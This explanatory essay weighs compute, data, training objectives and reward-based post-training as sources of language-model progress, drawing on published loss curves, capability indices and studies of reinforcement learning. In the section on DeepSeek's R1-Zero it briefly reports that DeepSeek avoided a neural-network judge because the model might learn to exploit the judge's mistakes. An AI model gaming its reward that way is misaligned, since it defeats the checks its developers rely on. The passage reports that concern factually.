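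Better data may explain much of this. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the effect of replacing GPT-2's design with that of OLMo 2, a recent open model, with the effect of replacing GPT-2-era web text with a heavily filtered collection from 2025. They attribute most of the progress to data. But the newer collection is far larger than the old one, which had about 9 billion tokens, so "better data" can include more data, which is a form of scale. As with phi-1, such comparisons can also leave out the compute that went into a stronger model that wrote some of the training text.

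The price of using a model is easier to observe than the compute behind it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the price of a given level of performance was falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* put the average fall at about 13-fold a year. The price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than that, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, a 750-fold drop.

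The price of a model's answers can fall for reasons other than more efficient training, such as changes in chips, competition and how efficiently a company runs its models. Developers can also lower the cost of running a model by spending more on training it, in which case part of the fall in price is a result of scale. Qwen3-8B, for instance, took more training compute than GPT-3 but is so much smaller that it needs far less compute for each token it generates.

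Companies' own explanations don't settle the question either. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research as a whole. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that Google attributed the model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. But larger or better-organised research teams can also produce better methods, so this explanation doesn't separate compute from methods. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that a month later Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

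Spending on compute is still rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. As long as compute and methods improve together, it will still be hard to separate their effects using historical data.

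### The objective that never appears in the accounts

Like the scaling-law studies, these studies can't measure what next-word prediction contributed, because the objective hardly varied. Ho and colleagues scored every model by how well it predicted the next token, and Gundlach and colleagues trained both LSTMs and transformers to predict it.

A small share for "better methods" is no evidence that the choice of objective was unimportant. Suppose every developer since 2012 had used another objective that needed ten times as much compute to reach any given loss. All the models would have been worse, but the factor of ten would have cancelled out of every comparison between an earlier model and a later one. Ho and colleagues would therefore have found the same halving time and attributed the same share of progress to scaling.

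The closest substitute is to compare these figures with direct tests of training objectives, in which masked diffusion needed roughly 3 to 18 times as much compute as next-word prediction, depending on the design and the scoring method. That gap is similar to the transformer's advantage over LSTMs in small experiments, and far smaller than the million-fold growth in physical compute. But the LSTM's disadvantage also looked modest at small scales, and researchers have not measured the gap between objectives at the scale of the leading models.

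## Capability gained after pretraining

Studies of training objectives and scaling mostly measure how well a model predicts text. Since about 2024, developers have also put growing effort into a later stage of training, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards successful attempts. Some of the largest recent gains came from this stage with almost no change in pretraining loss, so neither next-word prediction nor the scale of pretraining fully explains them. Researchers disagree about whether rewards create new abilities or bring out abilities the model already had from pretraining.

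### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply to tasks that a program can check, such as a calculation with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The training program gives the model a task.
2. The model writes several attempts, choosing each token at random according to its own probabilities.
3. A checker rewards each attempt, for instance with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
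4. The program subtracts the group's average reward from the reward for each attempt.
5. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less probable.

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. In its simplest form, the adjustment moves the parameters in the direction that increases

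$$\sum_{i} (r_i - \bar{r}) \sum_{t} \log p(y_{i,t} \mid \text{task}, y_{i,1}, \ldots, y_{i,t-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward and $y_{i,t}$ is the attempt's token number $t$.

The inner sum is the same sum of log-probabilities that pretraining increases, but the tokens come from the model's own attempts and the reward sets their weight. *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) illustrates the difference with two chess programs. One learns from grandmasters' games to predict the move a grandmaster would make, while the other explores its own games and picks the move most likely to win. A language model trained with rewards still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities no longer describe only what people have written.

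Rewards provide much less information than text. A document of 1,000 tokens gives a model 1,000 tokens to predict, while an attempt of 1,000 tokens ends in a single right-or-wrong result, which carries at most one bit. If all eight attempts at a task fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts will have at least one success in 57% of groups of eight, compared with less than 1% of groups for a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts.

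Reinforcement learning needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds. An untrained network that chose evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in $10^{47}$ attempts. Pretraining raises the odds enough for rewards to be useful.

### OpenAI's loss series

Pachocki regards most of modern AI as ways of harnessing a trained compressor. He published the losses of OpenAI's base models partly to propose that developers base shared safety limits on them. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

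A fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 means the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from 40% to 47%. A compressor built on the better model would need about 16% less space for the same code. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* released a broad range of new results from an internal model, so a fairly small improvement in prediction seems to have accompanied a large change in what models could do.

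A loss of 0.76 may not be enough by itself for original mathematics, because the loss describes the base model, while the results came from a finished system. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki notes that reasoning at length before answering does not lower a model's perplexity. He also expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but past losses are of little help in predicting which ones. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as remarking that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the chart.

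### A plateau followed by a rapid fall

Mowshowitz notes that on OpenAI's chart, loss changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5, and then fell rapidly starting with GPT-5.3. Figures in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, fit this account. The report gives a loss of 0.904 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, which is barely below GPT-4's. It gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November 2026.

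The later fall is evidence against reading the plateau as the limit of next-word prediction. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests a simpler explanation, that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. In March 2026 it finished a base model known as Spud, which combined two years of research, and it then had spare computing power to scale up further. gw treats this as the default explanation, not an established fact. If it is right, post-training kept improving OpenAI's models while pretraining stalled, and pretraining could improve them further once the company fixed its problems.

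The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI measured loss only on code, and its recent models may have been trained on a larger share of code. That would lower the measured loss without improving their predictions of other text as much. Mowshowitz doubts that the fall is an artefact but adds that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

Ivanov's measurements of open models partly answer Ord's objection. The models' losses on web text, code and a mixture of other material were strongly correlated, which makes code a less worrying choice of test text. However, OpenAI may have changed its training mixture more than the developers of open models did.

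Anthropic has also published a loss curve, based on its own data. According to figures in 机器之心, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It then fell by about 0.031 a year, reaching 0.225 for an unreleased Anthropic model by November 2026. Because the two companies use different data, only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Anthropic's curve also steepens, but much less than OpenAI's.

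### Higher scores at the same loss

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A model can therefore improve a great deal after pretraining while its pretraining loss stays the same.

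The clearest examples come from OpenAI. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length. GPT-4.5 was a larger model without that kind of training. Relative to GPT-4o, better pretraining was associated with a gain of 10 points, and much more reinforcement learning was associated with a gain of 22.

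These models are three of the four needed for a full comparison of the two methods. The fourth would combine GPT-4.5's pretraining with o3's reinforcement learning. If the two gains simply added up, it would score 159. It might score much higher if a better base model also learned more from rewards, or lower if both methods improved the same skills. OpenAI has not said how much compute each gain required, so the table can't show which method improved scores more per unit of compute.

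Claude models show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had losses of about 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Faisal reports that Kaplan concludes loss sets a lower bound on what a model can do, not an upper bound.

The timing of progress is also consistent with a large effect from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that scores on its index began to rise faster around the time reasoning models appeared. Many other things changed in the industry at that time, so the coincidence alone is weak evidence. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* looks at each company separately and finds that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. Each company may have sped up when it began training reasoning on a large scale, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain in early 2025 suggests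 that the change at Anthropic may have been more gradual.

OpenAI's loss fell rapidly in 2026, but capability indices show no matching acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from three researchers at METR that could explain the discrepancy. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, including those spent on reasoning. OpenAI's earlier models may have improved mainly in this respect, while its later ones improved more in pretraining. Capability scores could then rise steadily even though the source of the improvement changed.

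Loss can also be a misleading measure of the base model itself. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be highly capable. More realistically, 机器之心 reports that Kaplan warned a developer could use an objective such as text diffusion, or change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of a run, and get a worse loss without harming the finished model.

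Kaplan also argues that training compute has become a poor guide to capability. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP each, including some that advanced the state of the art. But $10^{26}$ FLOP is about 320 times GPT-3's training compute. Developers also spend compute on experiments, synthetic text and reinforcement learning, so a smaller figure for one training run doesn't mean scale has stopped mattering.

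### Ivanov's estimate for open models

The examples from OpenAI and Anthropic are only a few models, chosen to make a point. Ivanov looked for a more general pattern in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He fitted a formula of the form

$$S = a + bL + cT$$

$S$ is a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, $L$ is its base model's loss, corrected for the tokenizer, and $T$ is its release date in years. The constant $b$ measures how the score changes with loss, and $c$ measures how it changes with time at fixed loss. The fitted formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

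Ivanov estimates $c$ at 6.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. If two models have equally good base models but were released a year apart, the formula gives the later one 6.9 more points. Over the same period, the best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives the 52% figure.

That 52% can't all be credited to reinforcement learning, because the constant $c$ captures everything that improved over time without lowering the loss on Ivanov's test text, including better worked examples and better use of long reasoning. Some developers may also have trained on answers from stronger models. Because newer models tend to have lower losses, a sample of 19 can't separate the effects of loss and time very precisely. Ivanov found that reasonable changes to the method moved the estimate but kept it within the margin of error.

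The two rates also come from different groups of models. The 6.9 covers all 19, whereas the 13.3 covers only those that set new records among open models. Their ratio is a useful comparison, but it doesn't split any one model's progress into two parts.

Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Their developers may have more compute for reinforcement learning, and they can't learn from a stronger competitor's answers as easily as developers further behind can. His sample also leaves out the initial change from ordinary models to reasoning models. That change was large at OpenAI, where scores rose 22 points between GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 (April 2025), or 24 points a year, at almost constant loss. This is more than three times Ivanov's rate, though on a slightly different index.

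A limit on pretraining loss would give companies more reason to invest in post-training, which could then advance faster than it did when they were free to improve both.

### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a pretrained model could gain from training with rewards. It trained R1-Zero by rewarding right answers and the required format, without first giving the model examples of worked reasoning. On the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to over 70%. Its answers became much longer, and it began to check and revise its own work. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning because, according to a passage quoted in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, the model might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

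R1-Zero may have learned to reason from its rewards, or the base model may have already been able to reason but seldom did. Pachocki's description of experiments at OpenAI in 2023 is closer to the second interpretation. In *An Alien Mind*, he recalls that they showed a way of "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought".

Yue, Chen and colleagues tested these interpretations in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if at least one attempt was right. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, its chance of solving it within $k$ tries is

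$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves each one 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Rewards have made this model far more useful but reduced the range of problems it can solve. Yue and colleagues found the same kind of reversal on real tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with rewards did better on a single attempt, but their base models did better when both had many attempts. The base models also gave fairly high probabilities to the solutions that the reward-trained models wrote. Training a model on solutions written by a stronger one did extend the range of problems it could solve.

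*Spurious Rewards* (2025) supports the view that training after pretraining often brings out existing abilities. Shao, Li and colleagues trained a mathematics model from the Qwen family with random rewards, and its score on a mathematics test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must have already had most of what it needed. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards, so the result depends on what a particular model learned in pretraining.

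Other researchers object to counting any right answer as a success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses at a problem have a 63% chance of including the right one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if the reasoning was also correct. By that measure, the trained models kept their lead even with many attempts. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, which is a source of error.

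Training for longer may also matter. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. But the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, so the study compared two stages of post-training rather than a pure base model with a trained one.

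The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. A base model gives almost any text some probability above zero, so in principle it could produce nearly any solution, but in practice what matters is how many attempts it would need. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, and reinforcement learning raises the chance of getting each step right from 95% to 99.5%. The chance of completing the proof then rises from 0.6% to 61%. The base model could have found the proof in a few hundred attempts, so one might say that training only made it more reliable.

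For a proof of 1,000 steps, the same improvement raises the chance of success from about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ to 0.7%. The base model would not have succeeded in any realistic number of attempts, so for practical purposes the trained model has gained a new ability. The studies by Yue and others mostly used problems with short answers and models much smaller than the leading ones. They are good evidence that rewards can make existing skills more reliable, but they can't rule out that greater reliability adds up to new abilities on long tasks.

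### Rewards as part of pretraining

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), Dong and colleagues tried to combine the two kinds of training by using ordinary text as a supply of checkable tasks. The model reads the beginning of a passage, writes out some reasoning and then predicts what comes next. It gets a reward if the prediction matches the actual text. In the detective novel, for example, the model could work through the clues before naming the culprit.

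Researchers trained a model with 14 billion parameters on text from competition mathematics, concentrating on tokens that were hard to predict. When it reasoned before predicting, it predicted the next token about as accurately as a related model with 32 billion parameters. It therefore made up for being roughly half the size by using more compute on each prediction.

The method takes a lot of compute. If a model makes eight attempts and writes 500 tokens of reasoning in each, it generates 4,000 tokens to learn from a single token of text. The model had already been pretrained and had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers, so the experiment doesn't show that rewards can replace ordinary pretraining from the start.

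This method separates the prediction target from the way the model learns, which people usually treat as one thing. The target is still the next token that a person wrote, but the model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Developers can also mix the methods in the other direction. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's observation that a company facing a limit on pretraining could move ordinary next-token prediction into its reinforcement-learning stage. The credit given to each stage would then depend partly on what the company called it.

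### Sutton's objection to predicting text

In a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argued that next-word prediction gives a model no real goal. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he thinks a goal has to concern the world outside the model. Predicting the next token of a document doesn't change the document or anything else. People often cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson* in support of large language models, but he doubts that these models are the best example of its argument, because they rely so heavily on human knowledge.

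A model trained on text also learns what a person would say in a situation, which differs from learning what would happen if the model acted. It might accurately predict how an engineer would describe repairing a pump without ever finding out whether the repair works, while an agent that tries the repair finds out by seeing the result. Sutton expects systems that learn continually from this kind of experience to overtake those that start from human text.

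Patel replied that imitation and experience can work together, since pretraining gives a model a reasonable starting point for learning by trial and error. The way models learn from rewards supports him, because a model that never succeeds gets no useful signal, and developers have relied on pretraining to get language models that succeed often enough to learn. Sutton objects that a starting point is useful only relative to some standard of what is right, and that next-word prediction alone doesn't supply one.

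Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks supplies part of what Sutton thinks large language models lack. When a program tests a model's code, the result depends on what the code does, not on how closely it resembles human code. Sutton accepted in the interview that a mathematical proof can serve as a goal, but he distinguished this from learning about the physical world, where nobody can work out an action's consequences from rules alone. Developers also choose the tasks and rewards in advance, and a model's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it.

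One way to settle the disagreement would be to train a general language model on rewards alone, with no human text, and compare it with a pretrained model given the same compute. R1-Zero does not provide this test because DeepSeek had already pretrained its base model on trillions of tokens. The "Zero" means that the model learned to reason without worked examples.
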